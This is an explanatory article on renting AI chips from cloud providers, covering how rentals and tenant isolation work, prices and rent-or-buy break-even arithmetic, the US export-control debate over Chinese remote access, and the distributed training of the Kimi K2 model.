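# Renting AI chips over the internet: how it works and which AI tasks still need a chip on site

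## How a customer uses a chip in someone else's data centre

Cloud compute rental means paying to use, over a network, computing hardware that another company owns and runs. Customers range from a student who wants one chip for an afternoon to a laboratory that wants a hundred thousand for five years. For artificial intelligence (AI) work, they rent AI chips, which are processors built for the many simultaneous calculations that AI requires. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and its rivals first designed to draw images in video games. Rental price lists consist mostly of Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, and its newer B200 and B300.

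A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition, is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. Using it means multiplying other numbers by the parameters and adding up the products. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another, so a GPU can use thousands of small arithmetic units to do them at once, while an ordinary processor does only a handful at a time. Training is the long computation that sets the parameters from data. The program runs examples through the network, measures the error, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce it, makes the changes and repeats the process. Inference means running the trained network, with its parameters fixed, to get an answer or an action.

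The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Inference with a language model takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one), a multiplication and an addition. Training takes roughly six, because after each pass through the network, working out the changes to the parameters takes about twice as much computation as the pass itself. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion FLOP to produce one token, and training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 500 years to train the model. Eight thousand chips would need a little over three weeks if they could split the work without loss. This is why training happens on clusters, in which many AI chips on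 a fast internal network work on one job.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts often count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total above 15 million in early 2026. These figures are based on theoretical peak speeds, and real performance can differ.

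The customer reaches the chip over a network, whose quality depends on both latency and bandwidth. Latency is the delay between sending a request and receiving the reply. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. A connection through a satellite in high orbit may have enough bandwidth to stream a film and still take half a second or more to respond to a keystroke. That delay hardly matters for a training run but is far too long for someone playing a game.

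People rented time on distant computers before they owned personal ones. In the early 1960s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built time-sharing systems, which let many people at separate terminals share one large computer by taking turns too short to notice. By the end of the decade, companies were selling this kind of access over telephone lines. Cheap personal computers later replaced most of that business, but it revived in 2006, when Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began renting out machines at ten cents an hour. In 2010 AWS added machines with Nvidia GPUs, at first mostly for scientific computing. Demand from AI grew through the following decade and jumped after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. That jump gave rise to the neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, the best known, started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency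 miner with a stock of GPUs. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) counted 323 providers in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm's first survey of the market, in 2024, had counted 124.

### One rental from start to finish

US agencies use the definition of cloud computing in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), from the American standards agency NIST. Under this definition, customers order computing themselves without talking to anyone, reach the machines over an ordinary network, share a pool of machines with many other customers, use more or less as needed, and pay for metered use. The customer "generally has no control or knowledge over the exact location" of the machine, but may be able to choose a country or data centre.

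A small company might need eight H100s for a week to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on the company's own documents.

The customer first opens an account. A small customer can usually do this with an email address, a phone number and a payment card. For a large order, the provider's staff will want to know who the company is and whether it can pay, and export rules may require them to ask more. The account also controls what each user can do. At CoreWeave, for instance, a customer's employees sign in through their own company's login system, with a second factor if the company wants one, and each has a role such as administrator or reader.

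The customer then chooses a machine. Providers mostly rent out servers with a fixed set of parts, and eight GPUs per server is common for serious work. One of the larger types has eight B300 GPUs with 2.1 terabytes of fast memory between them, another 4 terabytes of ordinary memory, and a connection of 6.4 terabits per second to the other machines in its cluster (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available*, 2025). The customer also chooses a time. AWS's Capacity Blocks scheme lets customers book one to 64 machines, or up to 512 chips if each machine has eight, up to eight weeks ahead and keep them for up to six months (AWS, 2026). Smaller firms can be quicker. Massed Compute offers a GPU by the hour in about 90 seconds and a whole physical server in one to three days (*Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*).

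A scheduler, a program that matches requests to free machines, then allocates the hardware. Nvidia publishes software of this kind for companies that rent out servers. According to its documentation, each customer is allocated a set number of machines of a given type. When the customer requests one, the software picks a machine of that type at random. The machine automatically restarts, loads an operating system over the data centre's internal network and is then ready to use. For jobs that need several machines, Amazon places the machines in one booking close together on a fast network, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. On a large cluster, the customer also controls a second scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, which queues its jobs and distributes them among the machines. A CoreWeave customer creates a cluster, adds a pool of machines to it, and sets who may log in.

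The company now sends its code and its documents. A terabyte takes a little over two hours on an office line of one gigabit per second. Between two of the B300 machines just described, at their full rated speed, it would take 1.25 seconds. Because the office line is so much slower, customers try to move bulk data into the data centre once and leave it there. For the same reason, the model to be fine-tuned normally goes straight from a public download site to the rented machine.

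To start the run, an engineer logs in and types a command. The job keeps running after the engineer closes the laptop. Over the following days it sends back little more than progress figures and error messages, and it periodically saves a copy of the partly trained model to storage in case of a crash. Meanwhile, the provider's staff look after the physical machine through a small separate computer on the server's board, which reports temperatures and leaks and can switch the power on and off. Nvidia's software locks the customer out of that computer. The first operating principle in its documentation is "The machine is untrustworthy". This is a reasonable precaution, because a tenant with complete control over a server could otherwise leave something in it for the next tenant.

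At the end, the company downloads the resulting model. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter is a 140-gigabyte file, which takes about twenty minutes to download on the same office line. The large clouds typically charge a few cents per gigabyte to download data. The company can instead leave the model where it is and rent a smaller machine to run it.

Finally, the provider erases the machine. Nvidia requires data centre operators in its partner programme to do a cryptographic erase of every data drive between tenants. These drives encrypt everything they store, so destroying the key makes the contents unreadable in moments. The operator must also wipe the memory, including the GPUs' memory, and reset both the BIOS, which starts the machine, and the security chip that holds its keys. Under Nvidia's procedure for operators, a machine that fails a cleaning step stays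 out of the pool until someone fixes it. OpenStack's *Generic NVMe driver with secure cleanup* reports that OpenStack, a free software package for running clouds, had no way to erase one kind of drive and passed it on to the next tenant uncleaned. Data could leak that way, and something left on the drive could hijack the next customer's machine as it started up.

Over the week, the network carries commands and inputs to the chip and outputs back to the customer. The chip, its power supply, its cooling and the technician with the spare parts all stay in the data centre. The customer can use the chip for as long as the connection works and the provider allows it.

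### How one machine serves several customers

A server with eight H100s is more than many customers want, so providers divide it. They traditionally do this with a hypervisor, a program that runs on the server and gives each customer a virtual machine. A virtual machine is a share of the server that appears to its user as a complete computer with its own processor, memory and disk. Ordinary processors are well suited to this because they can switch between customers' tasks many times a second with little loss. GPUs were not designed for such switching, so providers usually use a cruder method.

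Providers assign a whole GPU to a single virtual machine, an arrangement called passthrough. The hypervisor sets up a table in the server's hardware that confines the GPU to that virtual machine's part of the memory. The customer's software then runs calculations on the chip directly, without involving the hypervisor, at close to full speed. Amazon lists a machine with one H100 at exactly an eighth of the price of the eight-chip machine, so a customer who needs only one chip pays the same price per chip.

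Many jobs do not need a whole GPU. Several programs can take turns on one chip, but then a heavy job slows the others down, and the programs are only weakly separated from each other. Nvidia therefore offers a feature called Multi-Instance GPU on the H100 and similar chips, which divides the hardware into as many as seven parts, each with its own arithmetic units and share of the memory. A seventh of an H100 can easily run a small model but is useless for training a large one.

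Nvidia says a server with several tenants is inherently less secure than a server with one. It advises operators to set up the hypervisor to protect against "hostile or noisy neighbors", and its concerns include leaks through memory and through the processor's cache, a small fast store that programs on the same machine may share. But it says virtual machines probably suit most computing needs, at lower cost.

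With bare-metal rental there is no hypervisor. The customer gets the entire physical server and chooses all its software, including the operating system, so something outside the customer's control has to isolate it from other customers. CoreWeave uses a data processing unit, a card with its own processor and operating system that sits between the server and the network. According to CoreWeave, the card starts the server over the network, applies the firewall rules and wraps each outgoing packet of data in a label for that customer's private network, so that machines on other customers' networks never receive it. The customer has no access to these labels, even though it controls the server. Isolation is useful even to a customer that rents a whole data centre, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, because it may want to keep interns, consultants and partner companies apart.

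### Why the largest customers take whole clusters for years

Companies that train large models mostly rent bare metal by the cluster, partly for speed. CoreWeave, which sells bare-metal access, advertises better performance and shorter delays without a virtual layer. Its argument is most convincing for these customers, because small irregular delays add up when thousands of chips must wait for the slowest among them. Engineers on bare metal can also read the hardware's own logs to find a failing chip that is holding up the rest. And a customer that fills every machine in a cluster doesn't need software that divides machines among different customers.

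The long contracts have more to do with money and scarcity. The supply of rented computing no longer appears "unlimited" to the customer, as Mell and Grance's 2011 definition said it often did. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that the company's large blocks of capacity were mostly gone through 2027 and partly gone for 2028. Amazon holds some machines back for customers without a booking, but InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that users had trouble getting even ordinary machines on demand. In this market a contract is the way to get chips at all. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) gives the going terms for a B300 as a two-year commitment with 25 to 30 per cent paid up front. The terms come from a broadcast interview with Aran Khanna, whose firm Archera insures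 customers against commitments they turn out not to need. Khanna gains from making such terms sound alarming, but they fit with the rest of the evidence.

Customers who commit to a long contract also get a large discount. In May 2026, Holori's *AWS p6-b300.48xlarge Price* listed a machine with eight B300s at $142.42 an hour on demand and $61.52 an hour on a three-year plan tied to that family of machine. The plan is 57 per cent cheaper, but the customer owes about $1.6 million for one server over the three years, whether or not they use it. The contract protects them against rising rents too. Even though the H100 was already more than three years old, one-year deals for it rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to the index SemiAnalysis launched with *The Great GPU Shortage*.

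Providers want long terms at least as much as customers do, because they borrow heavily to buy the chips and lenders like to see signed contracts. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* says that the company builds to meet demand it can already see, and that its average contract lengthened from four years to five during 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, customers had committed to about $132.5 billion of future payments, some 36 times the company's revenue for that quarter, based on figures in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). A customer committed to one provider for five years carries much of an owner's risk, including the risk that the chips go out of date, without owning them.

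### Who owns the chip, who holds it and who runs it

"The cloud" covers several arrangements, which Mell and Grance sort by how much the provider runs. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents raw machines and installs its own software, as in the week's rental above. A managed platform includes the operating system and tools, and the customer brings only its application or training script. The provider runs the most when the customer uses finished software. For AI, that usually means a model behind an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The customer sends text, gets text back, and may not know which chip ran the model.

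In other arrangements, one company owns the chips and another houses them. A customer can buy chips and put them in a rented hall, where the landlord supplies power, cooling and physical security. This is called colocation. A cloud provider can also install and maintain its own hardware at the customer's site, a service Amazon has offered since 2019 as Outposts.

| Form of access | Who owns the chip | Who holds it | Who runs it |
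|---|---|---|---|
| Raw machines | Provider | Provider | Provider runs the hardware, customer all the software |
| Managed platform | Provider | Provider | Provider, except for the customer's application |
| Finished model through an API | Model company or its cloud provider | Whoever runs the data centre | Model company, with its cloud provider if it has one |
| Own chips in a rented hall | Customer | Landlord | Customer |
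| Cloud hardware at the customer's site | Provider | Customer | Provider maintains it, customer runs its software |
| Own chips on one's own site | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The customer has physical access to the chip, meaning custody of it, only in the last two rows, and in one of those the customer does not own the chip. A private cloud does not necessarily give the customer this access. Mell and Grance define it as a cloud that serves a single organisation; a third party may own it, and it may be on or off the organisation's premises.

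The API row often involves several layers of renting. A company pays to use a model, the model's developer rents the chips from a cloud provider, and the cloud provider may lease the building. Some of the most advanced models run on chips that the models' developers have never possessed. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the computing power that AI developers use from what they own.

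### Eight chips for a week, or for good

Amazon charges for Capacity Blocks in advance and revises the rates with supply and demand. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed eight H100s in its US regions at $41.53 an hour in August 2026. By 11 October the rate had risen 15 per cent to $47.76, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which its publisher keeps up to date. At that rate, the small company's week of 168 hours cost $8,023. Linux is free, but a commercial operating system such as Red Hat's would add about $310. Eight B300s for the same week would have cost $18,870 at the August rate of $112.32 an hour.

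H100s are cheaper elsewhere. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the price per chip-hour was $2.74 in completed neocloud deals, while the median advertised price among 34 providers was $3.53. These figures come from different data, so the gap between them doesn't show how much a customer could save by negotiating. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published by a rental marketplace, gives a full range of about $2 to $12. Prices vary this much because the same chip comes with very different networks, support and guarantees.

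Whether to buy depends on how long the rent takes to add up to the price. If P is the purchase price, r the hourly rent and c the hourly cost of running one's own machine, the break-even time is

t = P / (r − c)

Several figures are available for P, all from companies that rent out chips or broker rentals and so have no reason to make buying look cheap. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists a single card at $25,000 to $35,000, without the server. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) lists an eight-chip server at $200,000 to $320,000, but that is exactly eight times its price range for a bare card, which leaves nothing for the rest of the server. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* lists Nvidia's complete eight-chip system at $400,000 or more, which seems closer to the real price.

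The first part of c is electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips, which makes about 11.2 kilowatts, or $1.12 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The other costs are space, repairs, a network connection and part of somebody's salary. A reasonable guess for the total is $5 an hour.

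At Amazon's October rate, t = 400,000 / (47.76 − 5), or about 9,350 hours, which is nearly thirteen months of uninterrupted use. At the neocloud rate, t is 2.7 years.

However, few small companies keep eight chips busy day and night, and a renter can stop paying when the work stops. If the company needs the machine for only a fraction u of the time, buying saves it only u × r in rent, while most of the running costs continue. The formula then becomes t = P / (u × r − c).

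| Price of eight H100s | Per hour | One week | Break-even, constant use | Break-even, half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Capacity Blocks, October 2026 | $47.76 | $8,023 | 1.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Median advertised rate | $28.24 | $4,744 | 2.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Completed neocloud deals | $21.92 | $3,683 | 2.7 years | 7.7 years |

At the neocloud rate, the purchase never pays for itself if the chips are in use less than about 23 per cent of the time. GMI Cloud advises customers to rent unless they need more than 10,000 chip-hours a month for several years, or about fourteen chips running constantly. On the figures here, the number of chips matters much less than how steadily they are used. Eight chips in constant use pay for themselves in a little over a year compared with renting at Amazon's prices.

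The formula leaves out several factors. An owner can sell the machine afterwards, which shortens the break-even time, but has $400,000 tied up in the meantime, which lengthens it. Delivery takes two to three weeks according to Fluence and six to twelve months according to GMI Cloud, and that difference alone could decide whether a company with a deadline rents or buys. The formula also leaves out how often new chips are released. In the interview that Stevens reports, Khanna asked how anyone can sign a three-year commitment when a new version comes out every year. A buyer who needs 2.7 years to break even has made much the same commitment, and has to pay the whole sum at the start.

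## Three views on whether renting a chip is as good as having it

US export policy has long treated renting a chip differently from buying one. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. But BIS regarded cloud rental as a service, not an export, so a company in Shanghai that could not buy an H100 could lawfully rent one, even from a data centre in the United States. A BIS rule of November 2026 narrowed that freedom for data centres abroad.

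If renting a chip is as good as owning one, the ban on sales withheld very little. Some people who have studied the question think renting is as good. Others think the machine's owner keeps power over a renter that a seller does not have over a buyer, and a third group thinks the answer depends on what the chip is used for.

### Remote use as possession

Testifying under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 about the illegal flow of Nvidia's chips to China, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued most bluntly that renting a chip is as good as having it. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned "remote access workarounds" alongside smuggling in his opening statement, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, quote Huang as saying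 "regretfully" that he believed smuggling was happening, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked Huang whether a Chinese company using advanced Nvidia chips in Singapore over a network could develop meaningfully different AI capabilities if it had the chips in its possession. "There's largely no difference," Huang replied, as IANS's *Huang tells Senate there is 'largely no difference'* (2026) reports. He said remote access was not a loophole but "a feature of the last policy", which "had wisdom in it".

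This was awkward for Huang to say because Nvidia sells chips to data centres in Southeast Asia that rent them to Chinese customers. If he had wanted to protect those sales, he would have had good reason to call renting a poor substitute for having the chips.

The week's rental described earlier shows why a chipmaker would see it his way. An H100 in Singapore multiplies numbers at the same speed for a customer in Shanghai as for one across the street. The customer gets the same file of parameters that its own chips would have produced, and the chip's owner can't take it back. Britt asked about capabilities a company could develop, which mostly means training, and the purpose of training is to produce that file.

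The politicians who most want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips agree with Huang about the facts. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use as it regulates exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article that gives the fullest account of the arguments on both sides, quotes Lawler calling cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Tan reports that supporters mainly argue that a government contradicts itself if it restricts the sale of a chip but lets anyone with an internet connection use the chip's computing power.

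Supporters of the bill also say that a company can in effect export GPU capacity, in eeNews Europe's words, "without shipping a single accelerator card". IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank that favours the bill, describes what Chinese companies rent as "the same compute" that the controls forbid them to buy. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule in similar terms. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), he called remote access one of the loopholes China had exploited "for years" and said the best American chips were "simply not for sale" to it.

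So Huang and the sponsors start from the same premise but disagree about policy. Besides consistency, the sponsors have a military argument and a commercial one. Chinese companies can rent the same chips that the Pentagon uses in its automated targeting projects, so a rental could directly help a rival's military work. American companies have also spent billions of dollars learning to train the best models, and if Chinese developers can match those models sooner or more cheaply on American chips, they may take much of the world market.

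Another argument is that the United States loses bargaining power if Chinese companies can rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The Trump administration has used its control over export licences to win concessions. Tan gives the example of continued access to Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, partly in return for suspending new export rules. That bargaining power would be greatest for chips slightly better than China's own, which Chinese buyers might want enough to accept conditions.

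Britt then asked Huang whether the policy should change. He said a change would have "some benefits and some dis-benefits", and when she asked about the downside, he answered, "The opposite of that would be decoupling." He meant that the American and Chinese technology industries would stop depending on each other. Nvidia argues that wide access to American computing ties foreign developers to American technology. Developers who have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to stay with them, but losing access would give them a strong reason to learn to use Huawei's.

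Tan also argues that cutting off rentals could lead Beijing to speed up its effort to make all its own chips, and could provoke retaliation. After the United States extended its controls in 2025 to companies majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms, China put sweeping limits on rare earth exports, though American tariffs were part of the reason. The two governments agreed a one-year truce, but China still makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

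The rules would also burden other countries. A data centre in Malaysia would have to vet its customers for the US government and turn some away, and Malaysia's government might well resent American rules on its own soil. Owners of such data centres might then find Chinese chips more convenient. Tan concedes that this danger is not immediate, because Chinese chipmakers have few chips to spare for export.

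Both lists of arguments assume that renting a chip is close to having it, and the closer it is, the stronger both become. A ban on renting would hold China back more, but it would also give China more reason to retaliate and to build a substitute.

### The landlord's hold over the tenant

Someone who buys a chip can keep using it after a dispute with the seller, but someone who rents one can't do so for long. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) bases its policy proposal on this difference. Lennart Heim was then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Janet Egan was a master's student at Harvard, on leave from the Australian prime minister's department. They wrote the paper in December in response to a BIS request for comments on what to do about Chinese customers of American cloud providers.

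They said that a cloud provider sells computing power only at a point in time, and can reduce or stop it at any stage. The provider also knows how much each customer uses, because it has to send a bill. A government that can give orders to the provider therefore has a much finer instrument than a ban on shipping chips:

| What a government wants to control | After a chip is exported | While a chip is rented out |
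|---|---|---|
| Which country has access | The first destination, but not later resale | Yes, if the provider checks who its customers are |
| Who uses it | The first buyer only | Possible, with continuing identity checks |
| What they use it for | Nothing | Partly, since the volume of use shows the scale of the project |
| Whether they may continue | Nothing | Yes, at any time |

The table is based on how chips worked in 2023. Heim and Egan noted that researchers were looking for ways to build controls into the chip itself. Such controls would change the middle column.

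They also argue that banning only large exports leaves a danger. A few advanced chips add little to what one Chinese organisation could do with domestic chips. But once many buyers have a few each, someone can collect them into a cluster, and nobody outside China can then do anything about it. Nobody can collect rented chips this way, because they never leave the provider's building.

To use this advantage, Heim and Egan proposed a "know your customer" scheme, modelled on banks' identity checks. It would apply only to customers whose computing use passed a high threshold, which they set at 10²⁶ operations for a single training run, a figure from an executive order President Biden had just signed. They assumed that chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, in which case a run of that size in 60 days would need at least 48,000 H100s and would have cost about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour.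 At the $2.74 that neocloud customers were paying in October 2026, it would cost about $190 million, still far more than most companies could afford. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. When the customer reached the threshold, the provider would complete the checks or end the customer's access.

A customer renting tens of thousands of connected chips would be hard to overlook, because anyone renting that many has to talk to the provider's engineers, and in 2023 fewer than a dozen developers worked on that scale. Heim and Egan thought a provider could also tell training from inference without reading the customer's data, for example by checking network traffic, since a training cluster sends little data outside while a cluster that serves a chatbot sends answers to many addresses all day.

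They wanted the government to refuse large amounts of computing to organisations on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign bodies that American companies may not supply without a licence. They opposed refusing all Chinese customers because it would take business from American providers, push China to develop its own chips, and send Chinese customers to countries with laxer rules. They also thought a blanket ban was unnecessary so early, because they expected American developers to reach the next generation of models first. The US government would then learn of any serious danger before Chinese developers could exploit it, and could cut off the supply of rented computing, which it could not do with chips already sold.

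Tan reports two arguments for letting Chinese companies keep renting. The first is that a cut-off works only once, so using it early would gain little and leave the American government without a quick way to slow Chinese AI if it becomes more threatening. The second is that renting may let the government learn things about a Chinese laboratory's progress that the laboratory would keep secret on machines at home. American law allows the government to collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, and providers can technically see what their customers run, though they generally say they don't look. This intelligence is perhaps what Huang meant by the "wisdom" of the old policy. Tan thinks its value is an open question.

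Heim and Egan expected customers to try to get around the checks, perhaps by hiding behind a shell company or splitting one large job among several providers so that each part stays below the threshold. They proposed that providers ask who ultimately owns each customer, and that they compare their near-threshold users with cryptographic methods that reveal only the matches. They admitted that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. And if only American providers have to follow such rules, customers can use providers in other countries.

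Seven months earlier, two other research groups had reached much the same advice by working through legal questions. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) is a two-part analysis from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and CNAS, a Washington think tank whose full name is the Center for a New American Security. It first examines whether the US government could stop everyone in China from renting advanced chips. The rules then in force applied to goods, software and technology, so the government could only use its controls on "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, American companies, and anyone in the United States.

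One of the analysis's examples, a French company with a data centre in Indonesia, shows the problem with this tool. BIS could arguably forbid the company from selling computing time to a Chinese customer, but only if an American employee takes part in the sale. The French company could therefore avoid the restriction by moving Americans off its China sales team, while an American competitor could not. No other country had similar controls, so allies could not block such sales even if they wanted to.

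CSET had two more reasons to advise against a blanket ban, which it thought was unlikely to work and could do harm. Providers had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips they used, so BIS could punish a provider only if it later discovered that the provider had known. Chinese companies might also reach similar performance by renting or buying larger numbers of weaker chips that the controls didn't cover.

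The second part considered the narrower aim of keeping American cloud services away from China's military, security and intelligence bodies. Congress had given BIS clearer authority for this in December 2022. CSET thought this aim was more feasible, but only if providers first had to check who their customers were. Even then it would be hard, because civilian companies share technology with the armed forces under China's policy of military-civil fusion, which makes it nearly impossible to prove that any Chinese company is purely commercial.

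CSET still opposed controls in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a response to BIS's request for comments on the October 2023 rule. It said that the new rule already covered the most worrying case, data centres that Chinese cloud companies run outside China. It also argued that few Chinese organisations were likely to be renting from American providers as long as the chips available in China were not far behind, and that the United States would lose its view of Chinese AI development if it imposed a ban.

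Those judgments were about 2023. By 2026, according to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and people at the same institutions were emphasizing the case for restricting access. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) draws on the Chinese military's procurement documents. A visiting fellow at CNAS went further in *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, and called on Congress to bring remote access under export controls and require customer checks. The fellow cited Shenzhen University, which used Nvidia A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud although it was not allowed to buy them, as Reuters journalists discovered in Chinese procurement papers. Cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the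 government about them, so the control over renters that Heim and Egan described remained mostly a possibility.

Egan herself has stayed close to the 2023 position. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), written at CNAS, argues for "proactive partnerships" with other countries, which the comment to BIS had also recommended. In a January 2026 interview about chip sales to China, she told the Taiwanese broadcaster TaiwanPlus that preventing military use of advanced chips was "virtually impossible" (*Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage*, 2026). That remark is consistent with the column of her table in which control ends when the chip leaves the country.

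During Huang's testimony, Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania said that Nvidia's revenue in Singapore had grown from $2 billion to $23 billion in two years, and that "a good bit of that was remote access". When asked, Huang said that Nvidia had no system to make sure that Chinese users of clouds in Singapore or Malaysia were not on the Entity List. According to IANS, he told another senator that a chipmaker can hardly know the users several layers down the supply chain. Nvidia has begun to require customers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips, but not all customers will accept it. This is consistent with Heim and Egan's scheme, in which the cloud provider, rather than the chipmaker, checks customers because it opens their accounts and bills them.

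### Different tasks, different answers

Tan thinks some applications, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, still require physical access to chips. He considers rented computing "more than sufficient" for training frontier models (the most capable of their time), intelligence analysis and most commercial uses of AI.

Tan gives this division in a single sentence and spends the rest of the article on policy, so the reasoning here is inferred. A training run, like the small company's week of fine-tuning, needs little from the network while it runs. An analyst who has a model search a year of satellite pictures can usually wait a few minutes for the result, provided that the agency trusts the chip's owner with its secrets. Most companies that use AI want a document summarised or a customer's question answered, and they don't mind if the chip is in another country. A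 drone that has lost its radio link and is closing on a target can't wait, and it can use only its onboard chip, so a better rented chip wouldn't help.

Whether renting will do depends on how soon the answer must arrive and what happens if it is late. Neither a need for speed nor military use rules out renting by itself. Tan lists video games, in which a player waits for every frame, among the uses of rented chips, and he says renting can also serve intelligence analysis.

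This view suggests rules based on what the computing is for as well as who rents it. Tan would start with strict identity checks for organisations on the Entity List and their affiliates, and an audit whenever a renter passes a certain amount of computing. BIS could then examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train a frontier model. A Chinese company that rents servers to stream films would be left alone. Tan suggests that providers could identify such customers partly by the type of chip they rent, because streaming and storage don't need the GPUs that the export controls cover. He also thinks that a government that keeps restricting China's access to frontier AI will eventually have to put some limit on cloud rental.

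### Where the views part

Huang's view contradicts Heim and Egan's less than it seems, because he was speaking about what a renter can compute and they were writing about what the chips' owner can prevent. A Chinese laboratory could do everything on a rented cluster that it could do on its own, until the provider turned the cluster off. Whether the computing power or the owner's control matters more depends on the work and the market.

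The effect of distance can be measured. If the network delay is short compared with the time a task allows, the chip's location does not affect the result, and Huang's "largely no difference" holds. Tan's exceptions are tasks for which he thinks the delay is too long, or for which the connection may fail when the task needs it.

A fast connection is not necessarily reliable. A weapon can't depend on a remote chip if an enemy can jam the link, however well the link works in peacetime. Losing the connection for an afternoon does little harm to a training run, because the run continues without the engineer.

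The disagreement about control is over what providers and governments will do. The owner of a machine can cut off a renter, but Heim and Egan's case depends on the owner knowing when to do so. The Shenzhen University case counts against them, at least while no one is required to check renters. A cut-off also does less harm once a customer has downloaded the finished model, unless they need rented chips every day to run it.

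The last dispute is over how many chips a customer can rent. Tan mentions INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. He thinks that is enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one, and opponents of controls cite such cases to show that the problem is small. Heim and Egan's calculation involves a much larger order of 48,000 H100s. By October 2026, Amazon had sold most of its large blocks of capacity through 2027. Rented chips run as fast as owned ones, but that matters little to a customer who can't get a cluster of that size at any price.

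## Training large models on rented chips

A training run on a rented cluster lasts weeks or months, and the command that starts it arrives in a fraction of a second, so the customer's distance from the cluster has almost no effect on when the run ends. The distance between the chips matters far more, because they exchange data throughout the run and have to wait for one another.

### What the chips send one another

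Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the language model Kimi K2 in July 2025, and enough is public about it to work through one step of its training. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training methods, models that step on an assumed cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H100 chips, eight to a server. Nvidia's NVLink connects the chips inside each server, and each chip has its own 400-gigabit-per-second link to the other servers.

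K2 has about 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many for one chip's memory. The modelled cluster has eight groups of 256 chips, with one copy of the model split across each group. Most of the parameters belong to "experts", small networks inside the larger one. Each token passes through only a few experts, so it uses only about 32 billion parameters. The rule of six FLOP per parameter applies to those 32 billion.

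At the start of a step, the eight groups divide a batch of 67 million tokens among themselves. Within a group, the chips that hold the first layers of the network process the tokens and pass the results to the chips that hold the next layers. In each layer, the data for a token travels to whichever chips hold its experts, and the results travel back. At the last layer, the group measures how badly the model predicted the text. The computation then runs backwards through the same chips to work out how each parameter should change. Each group has processed different text, so its changes differ from those of the other groups. The groups average their changes, which keeps the eight copies of the model identical, and start the next step.

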